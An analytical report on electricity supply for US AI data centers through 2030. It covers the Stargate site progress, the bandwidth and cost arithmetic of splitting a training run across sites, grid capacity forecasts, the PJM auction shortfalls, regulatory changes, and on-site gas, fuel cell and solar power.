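In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 0.6 GW was operating at the Abilene data center. It halved that estimate within a week, after a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that only two of the eight buildings were in use.

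### Announced, under construction and operating

OpenAI's Stargate program shows how large the gap between these stages can be. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) reported that the five sites OpenAI and its partners announced in September 2025 were part of 7 GW of capacity planned over three years. By April 2026 the US plans had grown to more than 9 GW at seven sites, each of which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) examined that month. The capacities in the table are facility power.

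| Site | Planned | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.3 GW operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Roof going onto the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roof of the first building |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations |
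| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land |

Only about 3% of the planned capacity was operating at that point. Abilene then grew quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised its estimate of the site's IT power from 421 MW to 618 MW on October 28, and to 824 MW on November 1. Including cooling, that is about 1.2 GW, which is the site's full planned size and roughly an eighth of the Stargate total.

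Most of the rest is due in late 2028. A July timeline from Epoch AI (2026) shows the last of ten buildings in Shackelford County opening in November 2028. OpenAI said that Milam County and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Epoch AI now expects Lordstown to have 214 MW of IT power by then, but does not expect Milam County to be complete until the end of 2028.

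Builders put up the first two Abilene buildings in 12 months, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. They have not kept up that pace, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

Plans can also move from one company to another. OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over a 900 MW project next door. Adding Microsoft's project to a total that already included OpenAI's expansion would count the same power twice.

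Capacity figures can also be confusing because some cover only IT power and others include cooling. The developer of the Shackelford County site advertises 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI lists the same site at 2 GW because it includes cooling, which takes a lot of electricity in the Texas summer.

### Splitting one training run between sites

If a company could train a model at several sites at once, the size of the largest site would matter much less. In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out how a company might do this for a 10 GW training run. The plan has a dozen sites in the summary but 23 in the detailed design, each with 300 to 800 MW, spread from Illinois to Pennsylvania and Georgia. A 4,800 km loop of fiber-optic cable would connect them.

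The design relies on data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model, and training proceeds in steps:

1. Each site processes its own share of a large batch of training data.
2. From that share, it calculates a gradient, a list of how much to adjust each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets).
3. The sites exchange gradients around the loop and combine them.
4. Every site makes the same adjustment to its copy, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

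Only the gradients have to travel between sites, but they are very large. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, it can spend at most 4.8 seconds on each step. The researchers wanted exchanging gradients between sites to add no more than 5% to the step time, or about a quarter of a second.

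Part of the delay is the time light takes to travel through the cable:

4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds

The rest is the time needed to send the data. At 16 bits per parameter and 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) per second, this comes to:

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second = 192 milliseconds

Together they take about 220 milliseconds, within the limit. In the worst case, with the chips idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would last about five days longer. The bandwidth is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The data center buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total.

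The assumption about batch size is the most likely to be wrong. Beyond a certain size, adding more data to a batch hardly improves the adjustment, so most of the extra computing is wasted. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller experiments, whereas DeepSeek's V3 used batches of at most 63 million. If 63 million were the limit for this model, the run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and a 0.22-second exchange after each step could make it last up to 80% longer. Companies could reduce the lost time by using faster links or calculating during the exchange, but they could shorten the 24-millisecond delay only by moving the sites closer together.

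In another way, the design is harder than a real run would be, because it assumes that all the computing goes into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of data. Companies now use much of their training compute to have models generate practice answers and synthetic data, and separate sites can do that with far less communication.

Companies have already split training between data centers on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters at two sites 1,000 km apart. Microsoft is designing its Fairwater sites to work together over long distances. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that by December 2025, Microsoft, Google and other large companies were linking data centers of about a gigawatt each, which would let them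 split a 10 GW training run among ten of them.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get it. Splitting training between distant sites adds points of failure, complicates the software, and requires permits in many places. A future training method might also need more communication than the links between sites could carry. But a company that can't find 10 GW in one place could still train across several. Five sites of Fairwater's planned size would have more than 11 GW of IT power between them, so the modest plans for single sites in 2028 do not rule out a much larger training run.

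### How much of a site goes to training

A company that owns a large site, or several linked ones, will rarely use all of that capacity for one training run. AI companies also need chips for research and for answering users' requests, and some sites are shared, as Colossus 2 is by Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI estimates that sites draw 60% to 80% of their full capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

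The largest training run with a public power estimate drew just over 100 MW, about 8% of the IT capacity of Colossus 2, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's data on individual models through August 2026. That is no more than the largest runs drew in early 2025, although the largest site has grown more than fourfold since then.

Training runs have probably kept growing, given how much companies have spent on new sites. Growth probably appears to have stopped because the leading companies no longer publish enough about their models for outsiders to estimate the power used in training. Estimates also appear only after a model's release, months after its training began. Even so, no public evidence shows that anyone has used a gigawatt for a single run.

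For 2030, a company's total capacity is probably a better guide to the size of its largest training run than the capacity of its largest site. If OpenAI reached its target of 30 GW and devoted between a fifth (Dean's figure) and a third (Epoch AI's) to training, it would have 6 to 10 GW for training. If it used nearly all of that for one model, the run would fall within Epoch AI's forecast of 4 to 16 GW for the largest run.

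## How much generation the grid can add by 2030

OpenAI would need many gigawatts of new power supply to reach 30 GW, even if it spread its computers over dozens of sites. US developers planned to add 86 GW of power plants and batteries in 2026 alone, but not all of that would be available to a data center that runs around the clock. The figure is rated capacity, the most the equipment can deliver in good conditions. On a still winter evening, solar panels produce nothing and batteries can run for only a few hours.

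### From rated to accredited capacity

Grid planners count on only part of each plant's rated capacity when supply is tightest, and this part is called its accredited capacity. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* lists the shares that PJM used in early 2025: 95% for nuclear plants, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Gas plants get less credit than coal plants because their fuel supply can fail in winter storms.

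The share of its full power that a battery can sustain through a shortage depends on how long the shortage lasts. A 1 GW battery that stores 4 gigawatt-hours can supply 1 GW throughout a four-hour shortage, but only 0.5 GW throughout an eight-hour one. The table is based on eight-hour shortages.

| Type | Accredited share | Accredited capacity of a 1 GW plant | Rated capacity that provides 1 GW accredited |
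|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | 78% | 0.78 GW | 1.3 GW |
| Four-hour battery | 50% (assumed) | 0.50 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Solar farm | 13% | 0.13 GW | 7.7 GW |

The 7.7 GW of solar would generate an average of about 1.9 GW over a year, almost twice what a constant 1 GW load uses, but planners would count on it for only 1 GW in the critical hours.

The shares for solar and batteries fall as developers build more of them. Solar farms in a region produce at about the same time, so each new one does less to prevent an evening shortage. Once a region has enough four-hour batteries to cover short shortages, the remaining risk comes from longer ones.

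CSIS applied PJM's accreditation shares to every power plant in the country. Rated capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, but accredited capacity had not grown and may have fallen, because wind and solar had replaced coal. The calculation is rough, since each region sets its own shares.

Planners also want more capacity than they expect to need. The reserve margin is the amount by which rated capacity exceeds forecast peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. PJM aims for 20%, which it calculates will limit supply shortages to one day in ten years. For the year that starts in June 2028, PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives a forecast peak of 166.0 GW. PJM's figures imply an average accredited share of 78.34% across all its plants, so it needs:

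166.0 GW × 1.20 = 199.1 GW of rated capacity

199.1 GW × 0.7834 = 156.0 GW of accredited capacity

The second figure is below the summer peak because PJM sets its shares for the riskiest hours, many of which come in winter, when demand is usually lower.

### SemiAnalysis's forecast

The most detailed recent forecast of accredited capacity comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its data to subscribers. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes the firm's model, which tracks 40,000 generating units. The model uses satellite images and past construction times to estimate when each new plant will open, then applies regional accreditation rules.

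The US grid is expected to gain only about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. Developers will add less than 10 GW of rated gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027 because too few plants are far enough along in development. Solar and batteries will each add more than 20 GW of rated capacity a year, but much less accredited capacity.

The model also estimates how much spare capacity each region has for new customers:

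Spare capacity = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

By this measure, national spare capacity was close to zero in mid-2026 and will turn negative by 2027. Grid operators would then have smaller reserves than they want but could still meet demand most of the time.

The supply forecast is more credible than the predicted date when spare capacity runs out, because the date also depends on demand. SemiAnalysis expects far more data centers than most forecasters do. It expects them to grow by 21 GW in 2026 and apparently by 84 GW in 2030 alone, which is more than the 74 GW that Berkeley Lab expects all US data centers to draw on average that year. Since 2024, the firm has also told subscribers that makers of on-site power equipment would benefit from the boom, so a grid shortage would support that advice.

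### Checking the forecast

EIA's list of planned additions gives a rough check on the 15 GW. The table applies PJM's shares to the whole country and again assumes 50% for batteries.

| Planned for 2026 | Rated capacity | Accredited capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 5.6 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | 12.0 GW |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | 4.9 GW |
| Other, counted as wind | 12.3 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Total | 86 GW | 26.7 GW |

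Plants also close, and NERC counts more than 105 GW of confirmed or announced retirements in North America over ten years, or roughly 8 GW of accredited capacity a year. Subtracting retirements leaves a net gain of about 19 GW if developers finish every planned project on time, and 14 GW if they finish 83% of the planned capacity, as they did in 2025. Counting only 25% of battery capacity lowers the net gain from the full list to 13 GW. SemiAnalysis's figure therefore looks reasonable.

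In *The arithmetic of availability*, Sercy and Reed (2025) reach a similar result from different data. Writing for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, they applied historical completion rates to the projects waiting for grid connections. They expect 118 GW of new capacity to be available at peak times by 2030: 37 GW from gas and nuclear plants, 26 GW from wind and solar, and 55 GW from storage and hybrid plants such as solar farms with batteries. That is about 24 GW a year over five years, or 16 GW after the same allowance for retirements.

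NERC is more pessimistic, finding that 13 of 23 areas in North America could have too little supply at some point in the next ten years. From 2024 to 2025, fossil-fuel capacity fell by 21 GW while batteries, wind and solar added 23 GW at peak hours, a net gain of only 2 GW. NERC expects summer peak demand to rise by 224 GW over the next decade, up from the 132 GW it expected a year earlier.

Brooks and colleagues object that NERC counts new plants only if they have signed a connection agreement, which leaves out a much larger group still going through connection studies. When they included those plants and allowed for the many that will drop out, they found that most regions would have enough capacity for 2030. They also argue that NERC counts only electricity imports under firm contracts, although neighboring regions often help in emergencies. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest,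 imported more than 13 GW during a severe winter storm in 2021.

The argument about imports is strong because a storm rarely hits every region equally hard. The argument about new plants depends on developers finishing them by 2030, and Brooks and colleagues themselves consider delays the biggest threat to adequate supply.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, expected in its *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026) that every US region would have enough supply in normal summer conditions. It saw possible problems in extreme conditions only in New England, western Texas and the Northwest.

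### Why new plants take years

A new plant has to pass several stages before it can supply the grid. The times in the table overlap, so their sum is not the total time required.

| Stage | Recent time | Earlier time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a grid connection (median) | 55 months in 2023 | Under 20 months in 2005 |
| Delivery of a gas turbine | 3–4 years | About 18 months |
| Delivery of a large transformer for a power plant | 3–4 years | About 18 months |
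| Developing a gas plant from start to finish | At least 4 years | About 2 years |
| Building a major transmission line | About 10 years | |

The connection times come from Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Before a plant can connect, the grid operator simulates how it would change the flow of power at peak demand and estimates the cost of any upgrades. The developer then decides whether to pay. If it withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it, because those projects may have relied on upgrades that nobody will now build. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000. Most grid operators now study projects in groups, so they repeat fewer studies.

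Projects then need permits, and many fail at this stage or soon after. In PJM, about 57 GW of projects have finished their studies and received or signed connection agreements. But since 2020, developers there have canceled about 24 GW of projects that had signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite permit denials, supply delays and failed financing as the main reasons. Between January 2023 and January 2026, permits accounted for 29% of changes to project schedules in PJM, and supply problems for 23%.

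Gas turbines now take so long to arrive that a utility starting a new gas plant in December 2026 would be unlikely to open it before the end of 2030. Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient type, take four to six years in some regions. Aschenbrenner expected companies to build them in about two years. But the shortage may be easing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many more turbines have become available for resale, and they see a risk that orders have peaked for now.

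Late deliveries of transformers delay both power plants and their customers. A power plant needs a transformer to raise its voltage to the level of the transmission lines, and a data center needs others to lower it again. SemiAnalysis describes utilities that promise a data center 500 MW in 2027, then say they can't deliver it until 2029 because the transformers and circuit breakers will arrive late.

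Transmission lines take the longest. The length of lines planned or under construction in North America rose 45% in a year, to 41,000 miles, but NERC has not yet seen a large increase in construction. At least 390 of nearly 900 projects are behind schedule. CSIS found that new data centers in northern Virginia faced waits of up to seven years for power.

### PJM's shortfall

Northern Virginia is on PJM's grid, which also has the clearest public record of supply falling behind demand. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to being available in a future year in exchange for a daily payment per megawatt of accredited capacity. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of one such auction.

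| Year starting in June | Price per MW-day | Reserve margin secured | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

PJM's latest capacity auction, in July 2026, secured 6.8 GW less accredited capacity than required. The previous auction, in December 2025, fell 6.5 GW short, the first shortfall since PJM created the auction in 2007. NERC, using data from mid-2025, had not expected PJM to fall below its target until 2029.

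The last three prices equal the maximum that FERC allowed. Without that limit, the July auction would have cleared at $554.72 per MW-day, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. Data center owners could easily afford that price, since 1 GW of accredited capacity would cost about $200 million a year, compared with the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a data center with 1 GW of IT power. The limit protects households and other customers, but PJM acknowledges that it can discourage investment in new plants.

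Higher prices have so far brought in little new supply. New plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed 0.5 GW in the July auction. One reason is that PJM held the auction only 23 months before the plants had to be available, and a new gas plant takes at least four years.

PJM attributes the shortfall to large customers, mainly data centers, but lower supply also contributed. The forecast peak of 166 GW for 2028 is barely above the 2006 record of 165 GW. The region's eligible capacity has fallen from 208 GW for the year starting in June 2018 to 202 GW for 2028, while the target reserve margin has risen from 16.1% to 20%.

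The demand forecast is also changing quickly. PJM's *Planning* describes a January 2025 forecast in which summer peak demand rises by about 70 GW in 15 years, to 220 GW. Later that year PJM estimated that data centers could add up to 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. PJM has no connection queue for large customers, so it relies on utilities to report them. *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%* (Howland, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, cut its estimate of "high probability" data center demand by 40%, to 11 GW. Exelon had required developers to sign agreements for transmission service, which removed speculative projects.

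Other utilities lowered their forecasts too. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might now need to buy as little as 0.6 GW of extra capacity instead of 6.8 GW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If the 0.6 GW figure is right, more than 90% of the shortfall came from customers who will arrive later than expected or not at all.

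That would help in 2028 but leaves the outcome in 2030 uncertain. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator modeled several combinations of supply and demand. In the worst case, PJM would have supply shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its limit, according to *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026).

### How Texas differs

Texas connects new power plants faster than any other major grid. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, lets a plant start running before all transmission upgrades are complete if it cuts its output when lines are full. Developers elsewhere could choose a similar arrangement, but they request slower, guaranteed service for 87% of the capacity seeking a connection. One reason is that plants without guaranteed service do not qualify for capacity payments like PJM's.

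Texas has no capacity auction. Power plant owners earn money by selling electricity, and very high prices during shortages are meant to reward them for being available. This market has attracted solar plants and then batteries to store their output. Peak solar output on the ERCOT grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, and batteries grew from almost nothing to 8.6 GW.

Texas could still face power shortages despite its fast grid connections. Works in Progress reports that ERCOT expects supply to fall short of demand in the summer of 2028. In some congested parts of the state, planners already give new solar plants no credit when they study local reliability. NERC notes that Texas lawmakers have therefore given ERCOT more authority to cut power to new large customers in an emergency.

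In June 2026 ERCOT approved new rules, effective in July, under which it studies large customers in batches. Some can connect at their full size if they let ERCOT reduce their use when transmission lines are overloaded. Others can bring new generation and accept a limit on how much they draw from the grid. For example, a 1,000 MW site might agree to draw no more than 100 MW.

### Rules for connecting data centers, and who pays

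Elsewhere, state and federal regulators have overlapping responsibilities for large customers. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to write clear rules for data centers built next to power plants. The Department of Energy had also asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers larger than 20 MW.

FERC has not issued national rules. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM and MISO, to justify their existing rules or propose changes. It asked them to:

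- speed up connection studies
- stop the costs of serving large customers from falling on others
- accommodate data centers with their own power plants
- offer new services to customers that can reduce their use
- study new plants together with large customers nearby

The orders themselves changed no rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). They also leave out ERCOT and the parts of the country without a regional grid operator, such as much of the Southeast. FERC could still act there because it kept the national proceeding open, according to McGuireWoods (2026).

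The grid operators filed their proposals with FERC on November 16 and still need its approval. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a single year-long review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

In June FERC approved another PJM plan, a faster connection process of about ten months for up to ten large power projects with state support. But in October it rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power first to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

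PJM also plans a special purchase of capacity to fill the gap for 2028, with contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of up to $555 per MW-day. FERC largely accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months, mainly over how to divide the costs. PJM filed a new version on October 29, under which bidding would open on March 1, 2027 and PJM would announce the winners in May (PJM, 2026). Few new gas plants could open in the 13 months between then and June 2028.

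Under the revised plan, PJM would charge each area according to how much its large customers' demand is expected to grow between summer 2026 and the year starting in June 2028. Data centers already drawing their full power by summer 2026 would not add to the charge. States would have to make sure utilities did not pass the cost on to households.

Household bills are the main reason these rules are so contested. PJM's wholesale power costs rose 46% in the first part of 2026, to $56.7 billion, and its market monitor attributed 9% of the total to data centers (Howland, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, 2026).

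### Yearly additions and projected growth

The table compares how fast peak demand would grow under four projections for 2025 to 2030. It assumes that data centers' average demand is 82% of their peak, as it is for large ones in Virginia. It adds 51 GW of growth from all other customers to every projection except the utilities' forecast, which already includes those customers. The 51 GW is a Department of Energy figure that Sercy and Reed use.

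| Projection | Data centers, per year | All customers, per year |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 6 GW | 16 GW |
| Smith and colleagues, reference case | 12 GW | 22 GW |
| Utilities' forecasts | 18 GW | 33 GW |
| S&P Global | 24 GW | 34 GW |

PJM needs about 0.94 GW of accredited capacity for each gigawatt of peak demand, so these figures are roughly the amounts the grid would have to add. SemiAnalysis expects additions of 15 GW a year, rising to a little over 20 GW, with an average of about 18 GW. That average would cover the IEA's projection, but Berkeley Lab's reference case would need 3 to 4 GW a year more. The two highest projections would need about twice the expected additions.

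The gap would be smaller if utilities kept old plants open, or if data centers built their own plants or used less power at peak times. NERC has lowered its ten-year estimate of plant retirements by about 10 GW since its previous assessment.

If additions rise steadily from 15 to 20 GW a year, the grid will gain about 88 GW of accredited capacity from 2026 through 2030. A 16 GW training run would need almost a fifth of that, and Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster would need more than all of it. Even a 4 GW cluster would be hard to supply in a region already short of capacity. It would need almost eight times the capacity that PJM's July auction secured from new plants and upgrades.

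## On-site power, flexible demand and whether electricity is the binding limit

Even if the grid gains only 15 to 20 GW of accredited capacity a year, AI companies can get more power by building plants at their own sites, or by connecting to the grid and using less electricity in the few hours when supply is short. Analysts disagree about whether these options will be enough.

CSIS called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity in 2025. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella has said his company has enough chips but lacks sites with the power and cooling to run them, according to the research firm MacroMicro. Gartner, another research firm, suggests that access to power could limit AI by 2030, Amir (2026) reports in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*. Goldman Sachs warned in October 2026 that the US grid was becoming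 AI's biggest bottleneck, according to Madison Mills (2026) in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*.

By contrast, Anson Ho and three colleagues argue in a December 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, gives the main reason: electricity is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford a fast but expensive source of power.

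The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, looks beyond the forecast of 50 GW for US AI data centers in 2030. Another tenfold increase would bring them to 500 GW in 2035, which at full power would use about as much electricity as the whole country generated in 2025. Supplying that much could prove impossible even if companies find the first 50 GW easily.

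### What companies can afford to pay

Power generation makes up about 7% of a data center's cost, according to Dean and Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Podcast), so doubling the price of the power plant would raise the total cost by only about 7%. They estimate that the three largest gas turbine makers will earn $100 billion over five years from about 100 GW of equipment. If technology companies paid twice as much to get it sooner, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the manufacturers' investment at the current pace.

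The 7% figure is consistent with the plans for a real project. The Shackelford County data center in Texas will have 1.4 GW of IT power and 2.3 GW of gas engines, or about 1.64 GW of engines per gigawatt of IT power. Such engines cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, according to SemiAnalysis's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). At that price, the engines would cost $2.8–3.3 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or 7% to 9% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole data center.

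Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI data center can bring in $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, its revenue would match the cost of the power plant in only three to four months. But if chips account for 65% of the $38 billion and last three to five years, they lose $5–8 billion of their value each year. That leaves $2–7 billion before other expenses, so the plant would probably need to let the data center open about a year earlier to be worth building. Grid connections often take several years longer than that.

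On-site power is often much more expensive than grid power, mainly because the plant needs spare equipment, but the extra cost is small compared with a data center's revenue. A data center with 1 GW of IT power and 1.3 GW of facility power would use at most 11.4 TWh a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would cost it about $114 million a year, or 1% of its revenue.

These calculations support Epoch AI's claim that companies can afford to get power sooner. Whether they can get it sooner depends on how quickly manufacturers deliver the equipment and regulators issue permits.

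### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Large combined-cycle plants take too long to build, so data center owners have turned to smaller machines. The table gives estimates by Pandey and colleagues from December 2025.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery and installation | Time to reach full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months, then 2–4 weeks to install | 5–10 minutes |
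| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months, or under 12 if used | About 20 minutes |
| Gas engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months; large engines can take 10 months to install | About 10 minutes |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | A few weeks to install | Probably too slow for backup |

Engines are easier to manufacture than turbines because they run at lower temperatures and need fewer exotic metals. But a 2 GW plant would need at least 400 engines of 5 MW each. If each needed servicing every 2,000 hours, the plant would need about 1,750 services a year.

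Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit carbon dioxide but very little other air pollution, so permits are easier to get. They cost about twice as much as turbines, and their main components wear out in five or six years. In late 2025 the largest fuel cell plants in operation produced only tens of megawatts.

A single on-site plant also has to match the reliability of a grid with thousands of generators. The US grid supplies power 99.93% of the time on average, or all but about six hours a year. To come close to that, an on-site plant needs one spare unit for breakdowns and usually another for maintenance. For a 200 MW data center, Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30 MW turbines or twenty-six 11 MW engines, which is 35% to 43% more capacity than the site uses. Spares are cheaper when each unit is small, because a site that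 ran on one very large turbine would need a second one just as large.

Some AI companies have responded by accepting more outages. Data centers traditionally aimed for 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's new AI data centers aim for only 99%, which allows 88 hours, and have no backup generators. Omitting the generators saves about $1 billion per gigawatt. Training can tolerate outages because large groups of chips already break down fairly often, and a run can resume after an interruption.

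Power use during training can jump or fall by megawatts in less than a second, which is another problem for a small plant. Batteries or flywheels can smooth out these changes, but they add to the cost.

### xAI's power plants in Memphis

xAI used small gas generators to open its first Colossus data center in Memphis far sooner than a new grid connection would have allowed. Ostrovsky reports that the company brought 140 MW online in 122 days.

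xAI avoided the wait for new equipment by renting. Pandey and colleagues describe 16 MW turbines, small enough to travel by ordinary truck, that xAI rented from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, and 34 truck-mounted engine systems from VoltaGrid. Tesla batteries smoothed out changes in demand. xAI planned to run the site this way until it had enough grid power, then keep the generators as backup. Companies have since copied this arrangement, known as bridge power, at other sites, including OpenAI's Abilene site, which has ten turbines with a combined capacity of 360 MW.

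Gas turbines gave xAI power quickly, but they reportedly lacked pollution controls. They emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases. In a 2025 analysis for TIME, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed the turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center has challenged the site's air permits.

xAI needed a much larger power plant for Colossus 2, and Tennessee could not approve one in time, so the company built it just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators were more willing. Pandey and colleagues describe choosing a site on a state border as a clever way to improve the odds of getting an early permit. People living downwind might disagree, because the pollution also crosses the border.

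Ostrovsky cites the 122 days as evidence that power supply can keep up with AI. Memphis is good evidence that a rich company can power a large data center within months, and Colossus 2 showed that the approach also works at roughly ten times the scale. It is weaker evidence about the whole industry, because the supply of rental turbines is limited and few companies can choose between two states' regulators. Even in Texas, which approves projects quickly, an air permit can take a year or more. Pandey and colleagues report that permits have already delayed one of the largest Stargate sites.

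### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels need no fuel and emit no pollution on site, but solar farms produce only 15% to 25% of their rated capacity on average. A data center with a constant 1 GW load would need about 4 to 7 GW of panels to run on solar alone. It would also need batteries to supply 14 gigawatt-hours over a 14-hour winter night, as much as three and a half 1 GW batteries of the usual four-hour type can store. Several cloudy days in a row would require far more storage.

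Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that such a project, using panels that turn to follow the sun, would cover 20,000 acres (about 31 square miles) and need 30,000 workers to install. Fixed panels each produce less electricity but fit closer together, and the energy writer Austin Vernon estimates that a project using them would need only about 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers.

A mixed system avoids the worst of these problems. Solar panels could supply power during the day, while gas generators covered nights and bad weather. This would reduce fuel use and pollution, but the owner would still have to buy enough generators to run the whole site, so adding solar would do little to shorten the wait for turbines.

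### How much on-site power could companies build?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that on-site generation was the most viable way to build 5 GW clusters in the United States within five years. By June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected on-site plants to power well over half of new US data center capacity from 2028 onward. Many of those sites would connect to the grid later, but some might never connect. Meta designed its Ohio campus to stay off the PJM grid permanently.

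The forecast depends on how many data centers companies build. SemiAnalysis expects growth to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, and both figures are almost certainly annual additions. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, spoke on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 of about 20 GW of "incremental added capacity this year in America". The firm also expects sales of on-site power equipment for data centers to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. If 84 GW were the total for all five years, companies would add only about 16 GW a year from 2027 to 2030, far too little to need that much equipment.

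If yearly additions grow at a constant rate between those two figures, companies will add about 236 GW of data centers over five years. The calculation below assumes that data centers get all the accredited capacity the grid gains.

| Year | New data center capacity | Net gain in grid capacity | Share that needs on-site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 21 GW | 15 GW | 29% |
| 2028 | 42 GW | 17.5 GW | 58% |
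| 2030 | 84 GW | 20 GW | 76% |

So the prediction that on-site plants will supply more than half follows almost automatically from SemiAnalysis's high demand forecast. In Berkeley Lab's reference case, by contrast, the grid would fall short by only 3 to 4 GW a year, and on-site plants could fill the gap by powering a quarter to a third of new data centers.

Manufacturers would struggle to supply 50 GW a year of on-site equipment. GE Vernova plans to raise gas turbine production to 24 GW a year, and Siemens Energy plans to go from about 20 GW to more than 30 GW by 2028–2030, but those turbines must also supply utilities and other customers around the world. Bloom Energy, the main maker of fuel cells, has said it could reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Caterpillar's turbine business averaged about 0.6 GW a year from 2020 to 2024.

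The industry has produced much more in the past. GE alone shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, but orders collapsed soon afterward, which helps explain why manufacturers are now reluctant to build new factories. Technology companies can reduce the manufacturers' risk by paying early, and Dylan Patel says Google has put down deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say newer suppliers have grown much more easily than many people feared. Large growth in on-site power therefore looks likely, but reaching 50 GW a year by 2029 would require both old and new manufacturers to expand very quickly.

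The transformer shortage also affects data centers with on-site plants. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research group DRI, puts the wait for transformers at four to five years and reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centers planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation. SemiAnalysis, which counts far more new capacity that year, considers reports of delays overblown.

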